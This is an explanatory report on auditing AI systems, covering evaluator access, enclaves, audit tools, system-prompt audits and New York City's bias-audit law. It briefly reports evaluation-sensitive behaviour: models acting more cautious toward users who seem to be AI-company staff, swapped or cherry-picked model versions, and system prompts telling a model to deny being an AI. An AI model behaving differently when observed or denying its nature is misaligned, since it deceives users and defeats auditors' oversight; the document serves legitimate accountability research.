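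Under the opposite presumption, the small sample would not clear the chain, so a chain with a fair program would have good reason to supply the rest of the records. This seems sensible when the company holds those records, but it is hard on small employers, who may not have enough records to clear themselves. Even if 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women reached the cut-off, the sample would be too small to rule out a violation at the 5% level.

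Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for bias audits call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify whether the test should presume compliance. They add that a test presuming compliance can't confirm it, so an auditor can report at most that the evidence didn't disprove it.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone with access to a model's probabilities could work out parts of its design. Evaluators sometimes ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one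 to another. The developer's staff have to supervise evaluators as well.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can manage the risk of leaks from audits, as other industries manage similar risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface. It can also let them work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear plants admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300. Contracts can include penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also say that developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may spread more know-how than auditors do.

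That last point is persuasive for know-how but not for weights, because a thief who copies a model can keep using it. The safeguards strongly support letting auditors work on the developer's systems, but offer much weaker support for giving them a copy of the model to take away. Casper and colleagues warn that even an auditor working through an interface could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of internal values, and they say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

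Evaluators also need enough time with a system. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of the most capable models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but has little chance to design new tests or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

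The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access and basic information for a minor update; grey-box access and more information for a large jump in ability; and white-box access when the release decision depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly tie deeper access to higher AI Assurance Levels.

### Documents, and people to explain them

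Auditors of a frontier model usually want to know what was in the training data, how the company has set up the model for users, what the company's own tests found and which safeguards it uses. Companies can help even by sharing very little of this. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full test reports, an evaluator could check whether a low score for dangerous abilities reflected the model's limits or a weak test.

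The records an auditor needs may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that many developers see documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. Some companies also keep poor logs, and an auditor can't reconstruct the ratings a triage assistant gave last year if nobody stored them.

Too many records can be nearly as bad. Chiodo told Krywko that even a million documents are useless to an auditor without people to explain them. The hospital might hand over 40,000 files, one of which contains the setting that cuts off notes after 2,000 characters. An engineer might explain in five minutes that a colleague chose the limit for a demonstration and nobody removed it.

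But people forget things, protect colleagues and sometimes lie. The auditor should ask the engineer to open the setting on screen, look up the date of its last change and ask a nurse separately whether long notes cause trouble. Interviewing junior staff without their managers present also helps.

### Auditing without the company's cooperation

Outsiders have four main ways to examine a system whose owner won't help:

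- **Test accounts.** The auditor pretends to be one or more ordinary users and records what the system does. Researchers call these "sock puppets".
- **Paired queries.** The auditor submits two inputs that differ in one respect, as with Emily's and Edward's CVs.
- **Scraping.** A program collects large numbers of public pages, such as job adverts or search results.
- **Data donation.** Real users let the auditor record what they see.

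Paired queries are the best way to isolate a cause, but the auditor has to invent the inputs. Donated data shows what happens to real people, although volunteers may not be typical and their accounts differ in many ways.

In 2020 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch used data donation to study Instagram. It asked 26 volunteers to install a browser add-on and follow a selection of 37 professional content creators. The add-on recorded which posts appeared at the top of the volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch analysed 1,737 posts by the creators and found that 362 (21%) contained pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, or of bare-chested men. Such pictures appeared in 30% of the creators' posts that were shown in the volunteers' feeds.

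AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin, and Facebook, Instagram's owner, called the research flawed. The figures suggest that the volunteers saw more of these pictures than the creators' output would explain, but they can't show why. Instagram might have rewarded nudity directly or promoted whatever attracted the most likes. Only Facebook had the ranking formula, which would have helped to settle the question.

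Auditors can also study system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a language model for how to behave in a particular product. Companies rarely publish them. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. All but one of the products had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40% had at least one that worked against them. One prompt included an instruction never to say that the model was an AI. System prompts show what developers asked for, but an auditor would also have to query the products to learn whether the models complied.

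### Legal obstacles and safe harbours

By 2021 about 1,500 people had installed AlgorithmWatch's add-on, but a legal threat from Facebook ended the project. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. It also said the project broke European privacy law, because the feeds contained posts by people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch disputed this but shut the project down in July 2021 rather than risk a court case against a company worth about a trillion dollars.

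American researchers have also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who later audited pymetrics, wanted to test hiring websites with invented job seekers and employers. They and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test for discrimination may not count as security research, and a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

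Privacy and trade secrets can limit auditors' access even when the company has to cooperate. Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy law, which doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. Lawmakers can solve part of this problem by giving auditors a right to confidential material, as Illinois did for its audits of frontier developers, and by requiring auditors to keep it secret.

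*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers to make two promises to independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow established rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and under a technical safe harbour it would not close their accounts. To address the concern that criminals would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues make protection depend on obeying the law and the disclosure rules. They want someone other than the company to check this afterwards. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith, so a researcher with embarrassing findings could not be sure of protection.

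A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other people whose data the researcher has collected. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours only for auditors who follow best practice.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others propose standard report forms, disclosure schemes that cover more than security bugs, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. The centre matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only one company, users of the other models remain exposed, but publishing immediately shows attackers how to carry out the attack.

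### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data, so they do not depend on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must also pay for an annual audit. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers who need only public data, such as a searchable library of posts, apply directly to the company. Those who need internal data must first be vetted by a national regulator.

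Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They must request only the data they need and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves a request, it sends it to the company, which can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets. Harrow is far too small for these rules to apply, and a newspaper would not usually count as a research organisation.

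The European Commission has started to enforce the article. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches, one of them over researchers' access to data (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has challenged the decision in court. Meanwhile, the Commission has accepted X's plan for giving researchers access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 16 July 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the results should be visible in January 2027.

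By February 2026 the Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over data access. Amazon argued, among other objections to the Act, that having to give researchers access to data violated its right to privacy. The EU's General Court rejected the privacy argument, partly because the law controls which researchers can see the data, and Amazon appealed.

Researchers' right to request data under the EU's Digital Services Act now extends to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The deadline for compliance is the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million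 users. A researcher could probably get data on which news sites it cites before an election, but may have trouble getting data on conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search the web.

### Sharing a model without handing it over

Evaluators want to keep their test questions private, as developers do with their models. Questions that a developer sees can end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the next model's score will then mean little. One study found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined.

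The simplest technical solution is to run the analysis where the data is held. In 2023 outside researchers studied recommendations on the French video site Dailymotion this way, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. Dailymotion gave the researchers made-up data to practise on, approved the code they wrote, ran it on the real data and sent back only the results. They found no sign that the site disproportionately promoted highly suggestive videos. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) presents this as proof that the approach works. But Dailymotion prepared the data and could have refused to let the researchers study their question.

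A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. An evaluation works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed list of that software's hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
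3. Both sides check the hashes against the software they agreed on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both have approved the evaluation code, the enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The evaluation took less than two hours, but it used only GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The pilot showed that a company and a government body could agree on the procedure, but because the model and data were already public, it didn't test whether they would trust it with real secrets.

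Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report the first use of an enclave in which both sides had secrets to protect. In November they described running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on safety questions that no model had seen. The non-profit AVERI handled the questions and judged the answers. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which had an interest in the result, but they openly acknowledge the test's limitations. Google couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from open components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that handled its questions. A Google service also signed and verified the enclave's report.

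Encryption in an enclave uses less than 5% of the computing power. Most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code reviews. The largest models would need many linked chips. An enclave can't replace interviews or documents, and a developer that doesn't want an evaluation can decline to upload its model.

### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

A developer could show the auditor a careful model and give customers a cheaper one. The audited and released models could also differ by accident, since teams often change a model in the last weeks before release. Trask and colleagues cite a related problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where one frontier developer tested 27 private versions and published only the best.

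If the auditor can inspect the live servers, the most direct check is to compare hashes of the model, its instructions and its filters with those of the audited copy. A hash from an enclave is not enough, because it identifies only what ran in the enclave, not what customers receive. The auditor should also look at records of recent changes and ask the engineers who is able to switch models.

Without access to the servers, the auditor can compare the live model's behaviour with that of the audited copy. Suppose the auditor runs 500 patient notes through the audited copy of a triage model twice, and 97% of the ratings agree, with the rest differing because the model's answers involve some chance. The auditor then submits the same notes through the hospital's ordinary connection at different times. In the morning, 96% of the ratings match the audited copy's, but on a busy evening only 82% do.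 Chance alone would hardly explain the evening result, so the auditor should ask the supplier which model was running.

For this to work, the supplier must not recognise the auditor. It helps to use ordinary customer accounts, vary the wording and leave test dates unannounced. The model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the evaluator Transluce found frontier models somewhat more cautious with users presented as employees of AI companies, although the average effect was small. An auditor who logs in with a work address might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a patient would.

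The supplier may change the model after the audit, so the hospital should require the supplier to announce every change and log which version answered each request.

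## Choosing tools, and what the tools do not cover

An auditor who has obtained the triage assistant's logs still has to search them, measure how well the assistant works and explain the result to others. Many tools exist for this work, and most are free. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) classified 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors. They concluded that auditors have plenty of help evaluating a system but very little with the steps before and after.

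### What the 390 tools are for

The researchers collected the tools between August 2022 and September 2023 from research papers, news reports, government documents and web searches. They counted software, checklists and statements of principles as tools. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. The researchers sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. Some tools serve several stages, so the counts for each stage add up to more than 390.

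| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | a public database of AI incidents |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | a fairness checklist |
| Getting data through the company | 12 | an interface for querying a model |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | a program that copies web pages |
| Analysing performance | 116 | a library of fairness measures |
| Communicating results | 2 | software for charting a dataset |
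| Campaigning for change | 13 | a network for people fighting automated benefit cuts |

The count for standards is high partly because it includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents. Only 8% of the standards tools came with any code or data. Some interviewees found the checklists too vague, and others complained that they covered little besides fairness.

The researchers found no public registry of audit reports. They also found no tool for cleaning and organising an auditor's data, though a government auditor said "90% of the work" went into understanding tables and choosing meaningful measures. They searched in English and found mostly Western tools, so they may have missed tools that fill these gaps.

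### What auditors use, and why they build their own

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the most copied tools in the collection were general software for gathering data from websites. Developers had made 10,140 copies of Scrapy and 7,762 of Selenium, compared with 715 of AI Fairness 360, IBM's library of fairness measures. These figures include copies made for any purpose, and most people who copy Scrapy are probably not auditing anything. The 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is better evidence about auditors. In it, 62% of respondents used existing tools, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

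Many interviewees preferred to build their own tools. A journalist said that almost every investigation needs a custom program to collect data, and that these programs break all the time. Other auditors found that free tools couldn't handle data on millions of users, or that fitting them into their work took more effort than building new ones. Tools also decay when nobody maintains them or when a company closes the data source they rely on. Reddit and Twitter, for example, began charging high prices for access. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates.

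Some auditors also distrusted the tools' methods. The most copied tool for analysing performance was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that such estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair, yet official guidance often recommends SHAP.

An in-house tool can also give its owner influence. One internal auditor said that colleagues had to take the team's results seriously because the team had built the company's testing system. An outsider would have more reason to worry, since only the owner can easily check what such a system measures.

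### Whether the gaps have closed

Later reviews describe a similar imbalance. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools and found evidence that anyone had checked usability or effectiveness for only 82, even counting hypothetical case studies as checks. Of those 82 tools, 78.0% served developers, 9.8% served the people an AI system affects, and only 26.8% dealt with monitoring a system after release. These findings are not fully independent of the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, because the reviewers drew some of their tools from it.

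Companies do seem to use the tools more than they did. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2023, fairness testing was often one enthusiastic employee's own initiative. Later studies describe regular procedures, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence that companies use these tools than that the tools work.

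New tools include secure enclaves for confidential tests, tamper-evident logs and a method for auditing system prompts. They mostly help auditors obtain, record or measure things. Auditors still have few good tools for reporting the results and getting somebody to act on them.

### Five kinds of tool and their misuses

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation template | the developer's account of the data, tests and intended uses | a short standard document, such as a "model card" |
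| Fairness library | decisions, each person's group and sometimes the true outcomes | measures such as the impact ratio |
| Test harness for language models | prompts, a way of scoring answers and a model | scores and a record of the answers |
| Logging and monitoring software | changes, approvals and signs of trouble | a dated history and alerts |
| Report and complaint system | accounts from users, staff or journalists | a list of possible harms to investigate |

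A model card is mostly a set of claims by the developer, though readers often mistake it for evidence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that they often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what independent users get. "System cards" should cover more than the model, but according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) most leave out surrounding parts such as access controls and logging. Language models can now write the cards, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes. That could save developers time, but it could also produce a complete-looking card for a model that nobody has tested for bias.

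The usual mistake with fairness libraries is to calculate whatever measure the library offers without deciding what fairness should mean in the case at hand. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied 204 public projects that used such libraries and 4,212 posts about problems with them. They found that users often didn't know which method to apply or how to check the result. The best-known libraries, AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, do not directly test calibration, as *seeBias* (2025) points out, although the developer of COMPAS based its defence on it.

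Some libraries also include methods for correcting bias, one of which changes decisions at random until the groups' selection rates match. At the supermarket chain, this method could pass another 90 women at random, enough to match the men's rate and raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 1.00. The program would be no better at judging women's applications, but an auditor who looked only at the ratio would see a perfect score.

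A test harness sends prompts to a language model and scores the answers. People misuse it by testing one setup and drawing conclusions about another. If an auditor sent patient notes straight to the triage supplier's model, for example, the scores would be weak evidence about the hospital's assistant, because the test would bypass the hospital's own software.

Logs help an auditor find out what changed and who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) introduces free software that records events such as training runs, settings changes and approvals. Each entry contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. At the hospital, such a log could have recorded who set the 2,000-character limit and who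 approved it, though it could not prove that the limit caused a particular wrong rating.

Treating an intact log as complete is risky, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. A company that controls the whole file could also rewrite it and recalculate every hash. The researchers suggest adding digital signatures and timestamps from an outside service, which would make rewriting harder. They have shown that the software fits into common development tools but have not yet studied auditors using it.

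Many AI agents may lack even basic records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical, in six public agent projects. It argues that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of a later audit. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a program can be insecure and still keep good logs.

Incident databases and complaint systems can alert auditors to harms they hadn't thought of. Ojewale and colleagues note that the databases mostly record harms after the fact, often from second-hand reports, and may contain little information about causes. The number of reports also does not show the rate of harm. A chatbot with 40 complaints may be safer than one with 5 if the first has a hundred times as many users.

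### A worked case: auditing system prompts

AISPA, the method that Lin and colleagues used to study the system prompts of 88 products, combines a checklist with software and human judgement. Its eight headings are honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. An auditor marks each relevant instruction +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. The method excludes instructions that the product needs in order to function. This keeps the audit manageable, but it could miss problems with the product's basic purpose.

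The work has three rounds:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, goes through each prompt and proposes labels. Its instructions tell it to include doubtful cases.
2. Trained reviewers accept, reject or change the proposals and add anything the model missed. The study used six reviewers, who agreed closely in a trial on 20 passages and then worked separately.
3. Three experts settle the final labels. They keep a −1 only if all three agree, because a wrong accusation could harm a company's reputation.

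The final dataset has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Only 21 of the 88 products had protective instructions under all eight headings. The most common problems concerned users' choices, for instance when coding assistants were told to act without asking first. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." A single doubtful expert could block a −1 label, so 74 is probably an undercount.

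Lin and colleagues also report that the average number of protective instructions in a prompt rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 by late 2025. Average prompt length grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product and 0.1 problematic ones, but an Anthropic model had proposed the labels. Human reviewers checked them, so this may not have affected the ranking, but repeating the first round with another company's model would be a sensible test. Counting instructions also favours companies that write long prompts over those that train the same behaviour into the model.

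The prompts came from six online collections of leaked or published material. The collectors told Lin and colleagues they had extracted prompts several times to check for consistency. The researchers also compared the collections and found another copy of the same product's prompt for 50 of the 88. Only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%, partly because the copies came from different dates or included different material. The prompts are probably mostly genuine, but some may be incomplete or out of date.

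### Would better tools bring better audits?

AISPA supports the case for better tools, because labelling 88 long prompts under eight headings would have taken far longer without a model to propose the labels. Better tools could also make audits easier to repeat and help small organisations that can't afford to build their own.

However, a tool that is easy to adopt may achieve little. Developers may find a checklist convenient, for example, because it requires little of them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied auditing standards for software that analyses DNA evidence. It warns that designing audit tools to suit users' current habits can make them less effective, and recommends that standards state who must do what.

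The more serious objection is that auditors often lack power. Kun describes accountability as the ability of a body such as a regulator to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and argues that without a sanction there is no accountability. An auditor interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues wished for "something to force people to give me their data". Even better software can't force a company to share data or restore accounts it has disabled. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers share the adverts they saw.

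Tools can sometimes make up for an auditor's lack of legal powers. Scrapers and data donation let outsiders gather evidence without the company's permission, and publishing the results can embarrass the company into making changes. Legal powers also depend on tools, because a right to see records is of little use if nobody kept any. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, although this duty doesn't apply yet.

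Better software would probably help internal teams most, since they already have the data and someone who can order fixes. Outside auditors would usually gain more from a right of access and protection against retaliation. Lin and colleagues want developers to submit their system prompts to independent auditors before release. AISPA would work at least as well on official copies as on leaked ones, but most companies are not required to provide them.

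## Auditing an automated decision system for bias

A bias audit compares how an automated system treats different groups of people. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It applies to some hiring software. The city also prescribes the calculations, so one can follow an audit from the raw records to the published table.

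### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, but only if that output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

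Most disputes are about the word "substantially". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The supermarket chain interviews everyone who scores at least 70 on Harrow's program and nobody else, so it needs an audit. If it gave 30% of the weight to the score, 40% to a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30% to a phone call, it could use the same program without an audit, and the chain itself decides which of these descriptions fits its hiring process.

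A computer must also have helped to choose the inputs or their weights. If Harrow's staff had set every weight by hand, the program would fall outside the law, even if they had deliberately marked women down. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt.

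### The data and the calculation

The auditor normally works from historical data, the records of how the tool treated real candidates. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some vendors resisted handing them over, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made them harder to obtain.

Suppose that 600 people who stated their sex have applied to the chain's New York shops (the figures are invented). The impact ratio again compares each group's selection rate with the highest one:

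| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 46 | 23% | 0.77 |

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides whom to interview. For those tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, and divides the rates in the same way.

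The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of sex and race. The pymetrics auditors had left out the combinations. A worked example in the city's rule shows how much a combined ratio can depend on a single applicant. Among its 2,571 hypothetical applicants, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.79. Only 17 applicants are in that group and 7 of them were successful, so one more success would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

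An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The summary must then include the auditor's justification for the omission and the group's size and rate.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but this law doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

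The law sets no pass mark, so the chain could publish its 0.77 and keep using the system. Readers will probably compare the figure with the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact". But a ratio on either side of 0.80 is not enough to establish whether the system discriminates illegally.

### How certain the ratio is

If two more women had reached the cut-off, the chain's ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The usual way to allow for chance is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

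If *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men are selected, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*) = √(1/46 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.150

To get the limits of the interval, divide and multiply the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.150), which is about 1.34. The interval is about 0.57 to 1.03. It includes both 1.00, which would be equal treatment, and 0.60, which would be a serious disparity, so the data exclude neither.

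With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.70 to 0.84. The auditor could then reject equal treatment but still couldn't tell whether the true ratio was above or below 0.80. Settling that would take nearly 29,000 applicants, because 0.77 is so close to 0.80.

The city's rule doesn't require an interval. It mentions statistical significance, without defining it, only in the provision on when an auditor may use "test data" instead of historical data. But the summary must include the number of applicants in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can calculate the interval.

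Comparing every group with the most successful one is also misleading when some groups are tiny, because the top rate is then partly luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. In the city's second worked example, three of four Native Hawaiian men score above the median, which ties them with the top group at a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, their ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that traditional analyses avoid this by choosing the groups to compare before anyone looks at the data.

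### Choices that can reverse the result

The chain's 0.77 also depends on decisions that the auditor or the employer makes before dividing anything. Each row of this table starts from the same 600 applicants:

| Choice | Men | Women | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who reached 70 | 30% | 23% | 0.77 |
| Assume 60 more unsuccessful applicants were women | 30% | 18% | 0.59 |
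| Add another employer's records | 33% | 37% | 0.91 |
| Count everyone above the median score | 51% | 48% | 0.94 |
| Count everyone who reached 85 | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

The second row concerns missing demographic data. Suppose another 60 people left the question about sex blank. The city's rule requires the auditor to report their number and leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, measured how much such gaps could matter by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. If *x* people are missing, that group's true rate lies between *a*/(*n* + *x*), if none of them succeeded, and (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if all of them did. For the chain's women, this gives a range of 18% to 41%. At the upper end, women would be the favoured group and men would have a ratio of 0.74.

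Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that employers and vendors had published under the law. Some demographic data were missing in 83% of the audits, and a few audits lacked these data for more applicants than they included. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

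The city prohibits filling gaps in the data by guessing people's sex or race from their names, according to Groves and colleagues, but auditors said it still happens. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split, like the national population. If an employer assumed the same split among the people it selected, its impact ratio would be 1.00 however few women it actually selected.

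The third row shows the effect of pooling. Several employers may share one audit, and the chain may rely on a shared audit if it has contributed its own records. Suppose a group of clinics also uses Harrow's program and interviews 80 of 200 men and 320 of 800 women, or 40% of each. Combining its records with the chain's produces a ratio of 0.91, with women interviewed at the higher rate. The chain treats women no better than before. The ratio changes because most of the women in the combined data applied to the clinics, where both men and women had a better chance of an interview.

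Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. They also found reports from different employers with many identical results. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these reports, and nearly all of them described tools from HireVue. Shared data may explain the identical results, but the reports didn't make this clear.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the cut-off. If an auditor treats Harrow's program as a scoring tool, the rule calls for comparing how many men and women score above the median, which might be 58. Those rates could be about equal even if far fewer women than men reached the 70 needed for an interview. The city's first draft would have compared average scores, which can hide even more. If men averaged 60 and women 57, the ratio would be 0.95 regardless of how many of each reached 70. Using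 each employer's actual cut-off would be more informative, but a shared audit can't do this with a single figure because employers set different cut-offs.

An auditor can also choose records that produce a favorable result. Cen and Alur point out that the rules allow an auditor to leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could easily choose rows that "would give stellar results".

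Even with perfect data, an audit's result can depend on which fairness measure it uses. If an employer selects 96% of men and 80% of women, the impact ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women are five times as likely to be rejected. The supermarket chain's program could also pass under a different measure. Suppose that 160 of its male applicants and 60 of its female applicants were well qualified, and that the program selected 112 of those men and 42 of those women. It would then have selected 70% of the well-qualified applicants of each sex. Whether that makes the program fair depends on who judged the applicants qualified, and how.

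### What the audit leaves untested

Like the pymetrics audit, the required calculation doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An employer could use an app like that and still publish a table with perfect results.

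Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor doesn't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The law would not have required an auditor to check for this, and it might not have covered the software at all if the software used a simple rule written by hand. Disability is harder to audit than age, because employers often don't know who is disabled and the effects vary by disability. A timed game might disadvantage somebody with a tremor but not somebody who is deaf.

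The audit also covers only one step of a longer process. It doesn't show whether recruiters treat men and women differently at the interview, or whether the advert reached mostly men. The employer doesn't have to publish comparable figures for human reviewers either, so a woman who reads that the chain's ratio is 0.77 might ask for a human to review her application instead, without knowing whether the humans are any fairer.

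### How many employers comply

In a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. The study used a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had hired the university's graduates or offered leading internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

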